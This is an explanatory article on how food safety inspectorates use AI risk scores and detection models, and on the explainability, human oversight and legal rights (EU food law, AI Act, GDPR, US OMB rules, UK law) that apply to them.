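# Explainability and human oversight of AI decisions in food safety regulation

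## What do food inspectorates use AI for?

Food safety inspectorates are the public authorities that check whether food businesses and consignments comply with food law. These checks, known as official controls, include visits to restaurant kitchens, reviews of shipping documents, laboratory sampling and border examinations. No inspectorate can check everything. Over roughly the past decade, researchers and authorities have tried using artificial intelligence (AI) to choose what to check and to recognise hazards during checks. Governments and international bodies that encourage these tools usually attach two conditions, that officials should be able to explain a tool's output and that a person should review it. How much these conditions can achieve depends on where in an inspectorate's work the tool is used and what mistakes it makes there.

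### From choosing a business to imposing a penalty

Before a visit or border check, someone decides whom to check. At the premises or port, someone decides what to sample and which tests to order. The inspector or laboratory then establishes the findings. If they show a breach of the law, the authority decides the penalty, from a warning to a fine or closure.

Inspectorates ranked risks long before they had AI. In the European Union, Regulation 2017/625 requires member states to carry out official controls at all stages of production, processing and distribution, and at import. For certain plant products from countries with a record of contamination, the European Commission also sets how often border staff must check each product. It weighs the hazard, the violations authorities have found inside the EU and the rate of past border rejections, according to the Commission's *2025 Annual Report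 Alert & Cooperation Network* (2026), and it reviews the list of products at least every six months. AI adds a ranking computed from past records, often for each business or consignment separately.

Food inspectorates use two kinds of model at different stages of the inspection process. One estimates how likely a business or consignment is to be in violation, and officials use this estimate, called a risk score, to decide which to check first. The other, a detection model, flags hazards or violations in images, sensor readings, laboratory data or text. It is used later, when the inspector or laboratory establishes what was found.

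Inspectorates therefore usually use risk scores to choose which businesses to visit. A high score is not a violation, so an inspector still has to find a problem, such as mice or a warm refrigerator, before the inspectorate can impose a penalty. A detection model can contribute more directly to a penalty, because its output can become part of the inspector's finding.

The separation is not perfect. Inspectors find violations only in the places they visit, so if two kitchens are equally dirty, the one with the higher risk score is more likely to be fined. An importer also bears a cost when a container is held at the port for a test result, before anyone has found anything wrong.

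### What researchers study and what authorities run

The main survey of these uses is *Artificial Intelligence for Food Safety* (van Meer, van der Velden and Takeuchi, 2025), from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) and Wageningen Food Safety Research, a Dutch institute. It covers 133 papers published from 2012 to 2024, selected from 783 screened. Press accounts such as Food Safety Magazine's *FAO Report Highlights Needs for Responsible AI Adoption in Food Safety Fields* (2025) give the number of papers covered as 141, but the FAO report's own counts add up to 133.

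The papers fall into three areas. Scientific advice, which includes laboratory testing and research into the causes of contamination, accounts for 115 papers. Inspection and border control accounts for seven, and the other work of authorities, such as finding the source of an outbreak, for eleven. Six of those eleven concern setting priorities. Even with these six included, only about one paper in ten deals with inspection or with deciding where an authority should look. There is much more evidence on laboratory methods than on choosing whom to inspect.

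Researchers from the same two institutions have since published a journal review of 161 papers. Food Safety Magazine's *FAO, Wageningen Researchers Review Broad Range of AI Food Safety Applications* (2026) reports that this review also covers papers only up to April 2024. Both counts therefore probably understate the use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

Some researchers claim large gains in targeting. In 2023, Wu and colleagues built a model to pick imported food for sampling at the border, and the consignments it flagged were in violation up to three times as often as randomly selected ones. Sadilek and colleagues (2018) combined anonymised web searches about symptoms with smartphone location histories to find restaurants whose customers later looked up food poisoning. Van Meer and colleagues describe that method as more than three times better than existing ones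 at identifying problem venues.

Five national authorities also contributed descriptions of their own tools to the FAO report. FAO states that it has not necessarily tested or validated the tools and does not endorse them, so the descriptions are best treated as self-reported.

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides the clearest example of a risk score. On a typical day, a few inspectors at a port have to choose five to seven containers to examine or sample. The FDA's models estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that a sample will violate the rules, and compare it with a threshold that varies with the hazard and the staff available. The model for microbiological hazards uses more than ten years of import records, each firm's compliance history, and facts such as how long the firm has been in business. It predicted violations in 72,000 of 600,000 active supply chains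 (12 percent). This leaves port staff with many decisions to make, and the FDA describes the predictions as advice to them.

The FDA reports that in the last quarter of 2024, staff took 184 samples primarily because a model had recommended them and found them to be in violation. The samples came from 47 million kilograms of food. The FDA estimates that 9.4 million people escaped harm, assuming that people would have eaten all of the food in 500-gram servings and that one serving in ten would have made someone ill, whatever the violation was. These assumptions are hard to believe. The total number of samples staff took on the models' advice would be more useful, but the FDA does not give it, so readers cannot work out how often the advice was right.

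Other authorities use AI to look for emerging food risks before they have a particular business in mind. The Food Standards Agency (FSA), which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, runs a system called Signals that collects food alerts worldwide every 24 hours, translates them if necessary and sorts them by product and hazard. Its staff noticed a growing number of alerts about *Listeria*, a dangerous bacterium, in enoki mushrooms. Although nobody had reported an outbreak of listeriosis in the United Kingdom, local and port authorities tested the mushrooms and found high levels of the bacterium. The Singapore Food Agency has developed similar tools with Nanyang Technological University to follow food safety news and scientific papers on pathogens. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland scans for risks between six months and twenty years ahead, and its specialists validate the software's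 findings.

The FSA uses a large language model to turn the 40,000 free-text laboratory results it receives each year into tables. Accuracy matters because a single word can be the only difference between a report that milk protein was detected and a report that none was, which is a crucial distinction for someone with an allergy.

Italy's Istituto Zooprofilattico Sperimentale, a public veterinary laboratory, tried to infer from the genome of a *Listeria* sample which kind of food it came from. The models gave promising results on balanced American data, but their accuracy fell sharply on Italian samples. When the team reduced the possible answers to meat and non-meat, accuracy reached 85 percent. An authority that buys a model with good results from another country has reason to test it again on domestic samples.

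In *Generative and Foundation-Model Artificial Intelligence in Food Safety Analysis*, a review of 65 publications, Bahroun and Abdeljaouad (2026) argue that good computational performance does not establish that a tool using these newer models is ready to support decisions.

None of the five authorities describes a model that helps to choose a penalty.

### TraceMap

The largest recent addition is TraceMap, an AI platform for detecting food fraud, contaminated food and outbreaks. The European Commission (2026) announced it on 10 March 2026 and opened it to national authorities in every member state. TraceMap draws on databases that those authorities already fill, including the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed, through which they warn each other of dangerous products, and TRACES, the EU's system for controlling trade in animals, food, feed and plants.

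TraceMap displays supply chains as networks, helps officials find connections between operators, products and deliveries, and lets them search and filter the records, according to the Commission's public description in CSQA's *TraceMap, nuova piattaforma UE di IA per frodi e allerte alimentari*. Food Safety Magazine notes that before TraceMap, investigators relied on manual document checks and direct exchanges with other authorities.

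In its announcement, the European Commission wrote that TraceMap will speed up the detection of suspicious operators, but it did not explain what makes an operator suspicious. It named no type of model or scoring rule and gave no error rate. It also did not state whether an official has to review a result before an authority acts on it.

These gaps matter more for some uses than for others. When TraceMap links a batch of milk powder to a supplier, an investigator can check the link in the delivery record. But if the platform marks a company as suspicious because its trade pattern looks unusual, there may be no single document that can confirm the suspicion or rule it out, and the investigator needs to know what the platform based the mark on. The Commission mentions both tracing and better targeting of controls, but does not describe how much of the targeting the software does.

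The only publicly known test involved tracing. Investigators used a pilot version of TraceMap during the recall of infant formula made with contaminated oil from China. Sandra Gallina, who heads the Commission's food safety department, confirms this in her foreword to the annual report. But she credits the discovery of the common supplier to the gradual build-up of notifications and to cooperation between member states. It is unclear from her account how much the software contributed.

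### A district with 1,000 businesses

An invented example illustrates the possible errors. A district has 1,000 food businesses, 100 of them in violation, and its inspectors can make 200 visits. They rank all the businesses by risk score and visit the top 200, where they find 60 violators.

| | In violation | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited (the model's top 200) | 60 | 140 | 200 |
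| Not visited | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Inspectors find a violation on 30 percent of these visits. If they had chosen 200 businesses at random, they would have found about 20 violators, or 10 percent, so the model triples the yield. The 140 compliant businesses on the list are false alarms. The 40 violators that the model ranked too low are missed violations, and they make up 5 percent of the 800 unvisited businesses.

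Accuracy, the share of all businesses that a model classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. This model classifies 60 violators and 760 compliant businesses correctly, or 82 percent. A model that labelled every business compliant would be right about 900 of them, or 90 percent, but would find no violators. The FDA's reported accuracy of about 70 to 92 percent is therefore hard to interpret without the counts behind it. This problem is common in food data, where most samples are clean. According to Food Safety Magazine, the reviewers warn that models trained on such data can do well on low-risk cases and badly on the rare dangerous ones.

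The table also contains a row that no real inspectorate has, the outcomes for the 800 businesses that were not inspected. At the end of the year, the district's records show only 200 outcomes, 60 bad and 140 good. Those records would be the same whether the other 800 businesses included 4 violators, 40 or 240. This is the problem of selective labels, which arises because an inspectorate learns outcomes only for the businesses or goods it inspects. The district can calculate that 30 percent of its visits found something, but not that it found 60 percent of its violators, which is arguably what the public would most like to know.

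If the district's analysts train a replacement model on those 200 outcomes, it will have the same gap, because the outcomes come mainly from the kind of business that the old model selected for inspection.

The FDA's method of testing its models partly deals with this. Its analysts apply a new model to all active foreign supply chains, set the predictions aside while staff sample as usual, and later compare the predictions with the sampling results. The model therefore does not influence which cases are used to test it. But staff do not choose shipments at random either, and the comparison cannot show whether the model was right about the shipments they did not sample. The FDA also reports that 35 percent of the supply chains its models flagged had never been sampled before. This is encouraging because it suggests that the models do more than send staff back to supply chains they already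 suspect. It also shows how much of the import trade has no sampling record for the models to learn from.

### Why the errors differ

A false alarm takes some hours of an inspector's time, uses up a visit that could have gone elsewhere, and causes some disruption to a business that had done nothing wrong. The harm from a missed violation depends on the violation. A label in the wrong language may harm nobody, but *Listeria* in a ready-to-eat product can kill. According to Iraola Iribarren's *The European Union launches new AI tool to boost food safety controls*, about seven in ten people who caught it in the EU in 2024 needed hospital care and one in twelve died. The table counts every violation equally, so an authority that cares about harm would have to weight violations by severity, and might reasonably accept many more false alarms for *Listeria* than for labelling.

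The errors differ just as much in how visible they are. The inspector discovers a false alarm during a thorough visit, and the 140 wasted journeys appear in the district's accounts. A missed violation is discovered only if something else exposes it, such as a complaint, an illness that doctors trace to its source, or a later inspection. The British enoki mushrooms were contaminated when no outbreak had been recorded, and they might have stayed on sale without the foreign alerts. An inspectorate that judges its model by complaints will hear a lot about false alarms and very little about missed violations, so it may well adjust the model in the wrong direction.

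Authorities usually respond to the risk of error by keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or decide before a model's output takes effect. A reviewer's departure from the model's recommendation is called an override. For example, an officer in the district might replace a bakery on the list of 200 with a butcher from the remaining 800. The visit to the butcher will show whether adding it was sensible, but nobody will learn whether dropping the bakery was right, because it won't be visited. An officer who reviews only the 200 names on the list can remove false alarms but cannot find any of the 40 missed violators, because they are not on it.

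Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Visiting a business on the list partly corrects for this, because the inspector sees the kitchen herself. The other 800 businesses get no such check, and an official may come to treat a low score as proof that a business is clean.

Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a model produced an output, well enough to act on it or dispute it, so it varies from person to person. The FDA chose classical machine learning over deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, partly so that it could explain its decisions. The agency uses feature attribution, a method that divides a score among the inputs behind it. An analyst can read this breakdown, but a port inspector with a queue of containers may get less from it, and an importer who wants to contest a delay may never see it.

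A person can review a model's score without understanding it, or understand it and still decide no better than the model would alone. The American, British and Irish authorities all state in their accounts for van Meer and colleagues that people oversee their tools, but none gives figures for how often those people overrule a model or how many of its errors they catch.

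## What does the law require, and what can a business demand?

If an inspectorate closes a business or detains its goods, the business can usually demand written reasons and appeal the decision. It usually can't do either when the inspectorate only selects it for inspection, whether an official or a model made the choice. Most of the law behind these rights is older than the AI tools and doesn't mention them. Newer rules on AI give food businesses limited additional protection, because many cover individuals but not companies, and several are instructions or advice to public authorities that a business cannot enforce.

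The FAO report by van Meer and colleagues encourages authorities to keep people responsible for AI tools and to be able to explain those tools, but its advice does not bind any government.

### What EU food law already requires

Regulation 2017/625 binds inspectorates in every member state, whether or not they use AI. Under Article 9, they must check all operators regularly and at a frequency that reflects the risk. They have to consider the hazards of the product and process, the operator's record, how reliable the operator's own checks are, and any information that points to a breach. A risk score is one way to combine these factors, and the regulation neither requires nor forbids it.

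Article 9 limits how far an inspectorate can rely on a score. The duty to inspect covers all operators, so inspectors must eventually visit businesses with low scores too. The hypothetical district could limit this year's visits to the 200 highest-scoring businesses, but it would have to visit the other 800 at some point. This is a modest safeguard against missed violations, and it works even if nobody can explain the model.

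The rights to reasons and appeal come later. When an authority establishes a breach, Article 138 allows it to order a recall, destroy goods or close a business, among other measures. It must then give the operator written notice of the decision, the reasons for it, and information about how to appeal. Article 7 gives operators a right of appeal against only certain decisions, which do not include the choice of whom to inspect. Under Article 137, an authority that suspects a breach may check the operator more often or detain its goods. The operator can appeal against the detention under Article 7, but not against the extra checks. National administrative law may give businesses further rights.

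Article 138 requires an authority to give reasons for the measure it takes. An inspector who closes a kitchen because of mice has to cite the mice, but does not have to mention the risk score that prompted the inspection. Article 13 entitles the operator to a copy of the inspection record, which must state the inspection's purpose, but an authority can probably meet that requirement by writing "routine inspection".

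A detection model raises a harder problem because its output can be part of the finding. If the only evidence against a cheese is a model's reading of a laboratory signal, a notice that reports only that the model flagged the cheese gives the producer very little to dispute. However, Article 35 gives operators a right to a second expert opinion on samples and tests, at their own expense. Another laboratory can show that a result was wrong without anyone understanding why the model produced it.

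### Does the AI Act cover a risk score?

Most duties in the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and food inspection is not among them. The entry on critical infrastructure covers water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure, but not food. The entry on public services covers benefits and services that people receive, and the entry on borders covers people rather than cargo.

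The law enforcement entries come closest.

| Law enforcement use in Annex III | Would a food risk score fit? |
|---|---|
| Assessing the risk that a person becomes a victim of crime | No. The score concerns the business, not individual customers. |
| Polygraphs and similar tools | No. |
| Evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal case | No, although a tool that checks for forged documents in a fraud case might. |
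| Assessing the risk that a person offends or reoffends | Only if the operator is an individual and the work is law enforcement. |
| Profiling a person while detecting or investigating crimes | Only if the operator is an individual and the work is law enforcement. |

Whether an inspectorate does law enforcement depends on its tasks. The Act's definition includes any public authority with the power to detect or investigate criminal offences. Serious breaches of food law are crimes in many member states, and in Italy a branch of the Carabinieri, a police force, inspects food businesses. But planning routine visits is ordinarily administrative work. Recital 59, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, excludes tools for tax and customs authorities' administrative proceedings from the law enforcement category. It doesn't mention food inspectorates, but the same reasoning seems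 to apply to them.

A score for choosing which restaurants to inspect is therefore very probably not high-risk. A tool that a food-crime unit uses to select individual traders for criminal investigation is probably high-risk. TraceMap, the European Commission's new platform, is hard to classify because the Commission presents it as a tool against fraud, which is often a crime, but has not said whether it assesses individuals.

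Article 6 exempts from high-risk classification some Annex III systems that do only minor or preparatory work. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles individuals, meaning that it automatically evaluates their characteristics or behaviour. Profiling does not make a system high-risk if Annex III does not cover that system.

If a score did count as high-risk, four articles would matter most here:

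- Under Article 13, the developer must design the system so that the authority can interpret its output, and must supply instructions that state its accuracy and known limits. This information goes to the authority, not to the business.
- Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it.
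- Under Article 26, the authority must give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and, with special rules for law enforcement, inform individuals when the system helps to make decisions about them.
- Under Article 86, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

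Articles 14 and 26 require that a competent person be present and have the means to understand the output. None of the four articles requires an authority to show that this person's review improves the authority's decisions.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, such as machinery, to 2 August 2028. The right in Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably be of little use until the duties apply.

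### Why a sole trader may have more rights than a company

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to some risk scores. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. EU or national law can authorise such decisions if the law includes suitable safeguards.

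The SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21), issued by the Court of Justice of the European Union in December 2023, makes it harder for an inspectorate to argue that an official always makes the decision and the model only supplies a number. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender refused the loan. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would not usually have the information needed to explain the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

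Under the same test, an inspectorate whose officers simply work down the model's list would find it hard to argue that people make its decisions. Its argument would be much stronger if officers often changed the list and recorded their reasons.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), from February 2025, deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into that result. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over the formula would not. If the credit agency claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to show them to the data protection authority or the court, which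 would weigh the competing interests.

Neither ruling concerned an inspectorate, and both depend on a significant effect. I is doubtful that a single visit has one.

 

Every food business must by law submit to official controls whatever its score, so the score affects only when the inspector comes. In their guidelines on Article 22, European data protection authorities look for effects important enough to deserve attention, such as those that last a long time or exclude people. A few hours with an inspector probably don't meet that standard, but repeated selection over several years might. A long hold on a sole trader's only shipment of strawberries could ruin the business.

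The GDPR protects only natural persons. Suppose a model gives the same score to two identical cafés, one owned by a sole trader and the other by a limited company. The sole trader's score is information about a person, so she can ask for the data behind it under Article 15 and have errors corrected under Article 16, even if Article 22 does not apply. The company has no such rights. This makes little sense as food policy, since the kitchens are equally risky, but it follows from the purpose of a privacy law. Article 23 also lets member states restrict the sole trader's rights by law to protect inspection and regulatory work.

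### The United States and the "principal basis" test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the main rules for their use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), binds agencies such as the FDA and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which inspects meat and poultry. The memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch and contains no provision that lets a business sue. It also doesn't apply to the city and county health departments that inspect most American restaurants.

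The strictest duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, human health and safety. It also presumes that AI is high-impact when used for certain listed purposes, including "food safety mechanisms", emergency services, fire safety systems and traffic control.

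M-24-10, the Biden administration memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, also listed food safety mechanisms (Young, 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Its presumption applied whenever AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The current presumption applies only when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so a model that significantly influences a decision without being a principal basis for it could now fall outside it.

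OMB does not define "food safety mechanism". Most of the items listed near it are physical systems or emergency functions, which suggests that the term refers to something like the automatic controls on a pasteuriser more than to a ranking of containers to sample. But the list is not exhaustive, and a sampling model could meet the general definition because of its effect on health.

OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The classification depends on how much weight the AI's output carries in the decision. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in one of the categories presumed to be high-impact without being high-impact itself, if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision.

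The FDA describes its import models' predictions as advice to port staff, which is a reason not to class the models as high impact. But the agency also says that staff took some samples primarily because a model had recommended them. For those samples at least, the recommendation seems to have been a principal basis for the decision to sample. The FDA could still argue that taking a sample has no significant effect by itself, and that the laboratory result is the basis for any refusal. This argument is stronger for effects on importers than for effects on public health, because a container that staff don't sample may reach consumers untested.

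If an agency classifies a tool as high-impact, it must test the tool before use, complete an impact assessment with an independent reviewer, monitor the tool's performance and train the staff who operate it. It must also ensure suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal. OMB's definition of high impact refers to effects on an "individual or entity", but the review and appeal duty refers only to individuals, so it is unclear whether that duty applies to importing companies. Agencies can extend an existing appeal process to cover AI. Federal food law already gives importers notice and a chance to present evidence before the FDA refuses a shipment.

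Small, short pilots are exempt from these duties if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. On explainability, OMB says only that agency policies "should aim to" favour models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible", and no provision entitles a business to an explanation of its score.

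### How American agencies classify their tools

Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually, but lets them certify some uses of off-the-shelf commercial AI on a form without listing each one. FedScoop (2026), a news site that covers federal technology, reports that a government shutdown delayed the deadline for the 2025 inventories to 28 January 2026.

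The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, HHS classifies only two of the nearly 450 AI uses in its inventory as high-impact. One would verify the identity of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied children, and the other belongs to the agency that runs Medicare. Neither is an FDA tool. HHS presumed that another 13 uses were high-impact, then decided that they were not. By comparison, high-impact uses make up 23 percent of the inventory at the Department of Homeland Security and 59 percent at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

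Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that HHS appeared to be using the words "a principal basis" as a workaround, and that the published justifications were only two sentences long. The low number does not prove him right, since a department may have many minor uses. But outsiders can't check the classification from two sentences, and HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

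At USDA, the problem is more basic. The department updated its public list of AI uses, now called the *Super Intelligence Inventory* (2026), in January 2026. In May, the USDA Office of Inspector General published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), an inspection of how the department governs AI. Inspectors picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested high impact and asked for the reviews that should have determined whether they were. The department's technology office had not performed or documented these reviews as OMB requires. USDA also missed the 3 April 2026 deadline for putting the minimum safeguards in place.

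The eight uses were not a random sample, so they cannot show how common the failure is across the department's 82 operational uses. Still, the failure makes USDA's classifications hard to rely on, including any for meat and poultry inspection. The technology office agreed with the findings and planned to require an impact assessment for every use, with a target date of 30 September 2026.

### The United Kingdom

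Great Britain kept its own version of Regulation 2017/625 after leaving the EU, and domestic food law gives businesses further rights when officers enforce it. In England, for example, an officer who issues a hygiene improvement notice must state the grounds for it, and the business can appeal to a magistrates' court. As in the EU, these rights apply to the breach, not to how businesses are chosen for inspection.

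The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of GDPR Article 22 with looser rules. Organisations may now automate significant decisions in most cases, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement". An official who approves a list without reading it would probably not count as meaningfully involved. Companies affected by a decision do not get these safeguards either.

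The government also requires central departments to publish algorithmic transparency records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. This requirement is government policy and gives businesses no statutory right to a record. Local councils, which carry out most food hygiene inspections, are encouraged but not obliged to take part. The FSA has published a record for a model that predicted hygiene ratings to help councils decide whom to visit first. Such records describe how a tool works in general, so a café cannot learn from them why its own score was high.

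In 2025, the Food Standards Agency (FSA) Science Council's *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* found no evidence at present that AI calls for new food law, provided that human accountability remains central. The council, which advises the FSA independently, based this finding largely on a workshop about four cases: risk assessment of manufactured foods, third-party certification, cameras that look for disease in abattoirs, and checks at ports. It noted that most applications were still in pilots or controlled trials. The finding therefore concerns tools that few people have used at scale, and the council made it conditional on continued vigilance.

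The Food Standards Agency (FSA) Science Council made six recommendations, most of which concern food businesses' own use of AI. It asked the FSA to publish guidance that AI must only support decisions, to monitor how businesses adopt AI, and to promote better data. It also recommended validation standards with an industry-led code of practice, cooperation with other regulators, and research into how people behave when they work with AI. None would give a business a new right against an inspectorate.

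In the discussion behind its recommendations, the Food Standards Agency Science Council wrote that AI must not replace human judgement in regulatory inspections, and that good practice would include logs that separate the model's outputs from people's decisions. It also suggested tracking how often people override or challenge a system. One participant in a council workshop argued that a button for challenging the output was not enough, and that the system should record who used it and how often. Such logs would help a business on appeal, because they would show whether an officer had made a judgement or had only confirmed the model's. But the council's advice is not binding, and existing food law doesn't clearly require an authority to keep such logs.

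### What a business could do with its reasons

The main argument against telling businesses why they received a high score is that they would game it, lowering the score without making their food safer. Suppose a butcher in the invented district has a score of 0.42, and inspectors visit every business above 0.35. The model starts every business at 0.10, then adds 0.18 for the butcher's two past refrigeration violations, 0.06 for the time since the last visit and 0.08 for poor online reviews. If the butcher learns this, he can repair the refrigerator and pass a new inspection. Or he can leave the refrigerator as it is and ask his friends to post good reviews, which lowers his score to 0.34 and takes him off the list.

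Gaming of this kind is worse than an ordinary error because businesses with something to hide have the most reason to try it. It also tends to go unnoticed, like any missed violation. But the example shows that the danger comes from particular inputs, not from explanation in general.

| Reason for the score | What the business could do with it | Safe to give? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own past violations | Correct a mistake in the record, or fix the problem | Yes |
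| The type of food it handles | Very little, short of changing its products | Yes |
| Time since the last visit | Guess when inspectors will come | Only in general terms |
| Online reviews | Post false ones | Not in detail |
| The port or product description on an import | Reroute or relabel the same goods | No |
| The exact cut-off for a visit | Stay just below it | No |

Similar caution applies to paperwork. Participants in the Food Standards Agency Science Council workshop warned that badly run businesses could use AI to generate impressive safety plans that nobody follows. If businesses know that a score rewards good documents, they will improve their documents faster than their food safety practices.

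In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice suggested explaining a score by saying what would have changed the result. Such an explanation is clear and practical, but it is especially useful to someone who wants to game the score, because it also tells the butcher how to get off the list. An inspectorate can reduce this problem by mentioning only changes that would make the food safer. It would tell him that a clean refrigeration record would have lowered his score, and leave out the reviews. Because this explanation is true but incomplete, a data protection authority or court should be able to see the rest, as in the Court's solution for trade secrets.

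Explaining a score is also less risky after an inspection than before it. Under Article 9 of Regulation 2017/625, inspectors normally arrive without notice, and explaining a score beforehand would warn the business. After the visit, the business already knows it was selected, and the remaining risk is that it will manipulate next year's score. An inspectorate can limit that risk by choosing some visits at random, which businesses cannot influence, and announcing that it does so.

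The law allows authorities to keep some information secret. Article 8 of Regulation 2017/625 protects information whose disclosure would undermine the purpose of inspections, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing it. American freedom of information law lets agencies withhold certain law enforcement techniques and guidelines if releasing them could help people evade the law. British law has a comparable exemption, subject to a public interest test. None of these provisions gives an authority a good reason to withhold a business's own inspection history from that business, which already knows most of it and is well placed to correct errors.

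The FDA has considered whether disclosure could improve compliance. In a presentation to outside experts, it asked whether companies would benefit from access to protected, aggregated results from its models, and whether this might prompt preventive changes or affect purchasing decisions. An importer who learned that the models rated a type of product from a certain region as high-risk could test its suppliers before shipping. The importer could also switch to a supplier whose record was too short to look risky. If the FDA had confused an importer with another firm of the same name and given it a high score as a result, aggregated results would not help. That importer would need to see the data the agency holds about it.

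## What counts as an explanation of a risk score?

An explanation of a risk score can be the rule that produced the score, a breakdown of which inputs raised or lowered it, or a statement of what would have to change to lower it. Which one helps depends on who is asking. An importer may want to check the record behind its score, while a port inspector needs a reason to open that container instead of the next one.

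### Who asks, and what they have to decide

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, drew on their experience of more than a hundred projects to work out who needs explanations of a public-sector model and why. They name developers, senior decision-makers and regulators, the staff who act on predictions, and the people affected. In a food inspectorate, their scheme would look roughly like this:

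| Who asks | What they decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Officer choosing visits | Whether to follow the ranking for this business, and what to check on site | Why this business scores high, and whether the reasons fit what the officer knows |
| Manager answerable for the tool | Whether to adopt, change or withdraw it | Which inputs drive the scores overall, and how often high scores lead to violations |
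| Business | Whether to dispute the data or change its practices | What data the authority has about it, and what would lower the score |
| Auditor or court | Whether the authority followed the law and its own procedure | How the score came about at the time, and what the officer did with it |

The officer has the hardest task. In the invented district, 140 of the 200 businesses on the list are false alarms, and she would like to recognise some of them from their explanations. But a butcher who has corrected two past violations gets the same explanation as one who has not corrected his. She can tell them apart only if she knows something that isn't in the data, such as that the first butcher bought a new refrigerator last month. The explanation helps by showing her that the score is based on old refrigeration problems, so she can see that what she knows is relevant.

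The manager needs an overview in terms that a food safety specialist would recognise. Amarasinghe and colleagues give an example from a model that predicts misconduct by police officers. A senior officer can understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years", but not "positive first principal component of arrest data", which is a statistical combination of several data columns.

An auditor may not need to understand the model. *A Preliminary Food–AI Readiness Framework for AI-Enabled Hyperspectral Systems*, a review of imaging tools that look for mould and its toxins, distinguishes explaining a model from reconstructing a decision afterwards. Reconstruction requires the input records, the model version, the threshold, any warning of uncertainty, the operator's action and the result of the follow-up test. The review treats these records as mandatory for high-stakes uses and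 an after-the-fact explanation of the model as desirable. The same priority makes sense for risk scores, because an inspectorate that retrains its model every year and deletes the old version can't reconstruct how it produced last year's scores, however good its explanation software is.

In 2020, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no well-designed user study showing that existing explanation methods improved results for any of these groups.

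### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation. An inspectorate might give a business 8 points for each past serious violation, 3 for each year since the last visit and 5 for a new owner, then visit the businesses with the most points. An officer can check a score by hand, and anyone who has the list of points can work out why one café ranks above another.

Logistic regression also adds up weighted inputs, but then converts the total, z, into a probability between 0 and 1:

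p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the inputs and the b's are their weights. Each weight has a fixed effect on the odds, so a weight of 0.69 for a past violation roughly doubles them. For a business with a 10 percent risk, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, and the risk becomes 18 percent. For a business at 50 percent, the same violation raises the risk to 67 percent. The model is readable, but the number of percentage points a violation adds depends on the business.

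A Bayesian network stores probabilities in tables and uses arrows to show which variables depend on which. Suppose half of the 100 violators and a fifth of the 900 compliant businesses in the invented district have an earlier violation on record. Then 50 violators and 180 compliant businesses have a record, so a business with a record has a 50 in 230 chance, or 22 percent, of being in violation. A network combines several facts in this way and can still produce an estimate when one of them is missing.

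Researchers have built such networks for food fraud. In *Applying federated learning to combat food fraud in food supply chains*, Gavai, Bouzembrak and colleagues (2023) used 441 fraud cases from 2008 to 2018, many from the EU's Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF). Their network connects fraud type with product category, year, country of origin and reporting country. They mainly wanted to show that it could learn from three separate databases without the data leaving their owners. Trained this way, it reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.86 when trained on pooled data. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *A Bayesian Approach to Predict Food Fraud Type and Point of Adulteration*, Soon and Abdul Wahab (2022) built a similar network from 715 notifications, dated 1979 to 2018, in a food adulteration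 registry and tested it on 80 from 2019.

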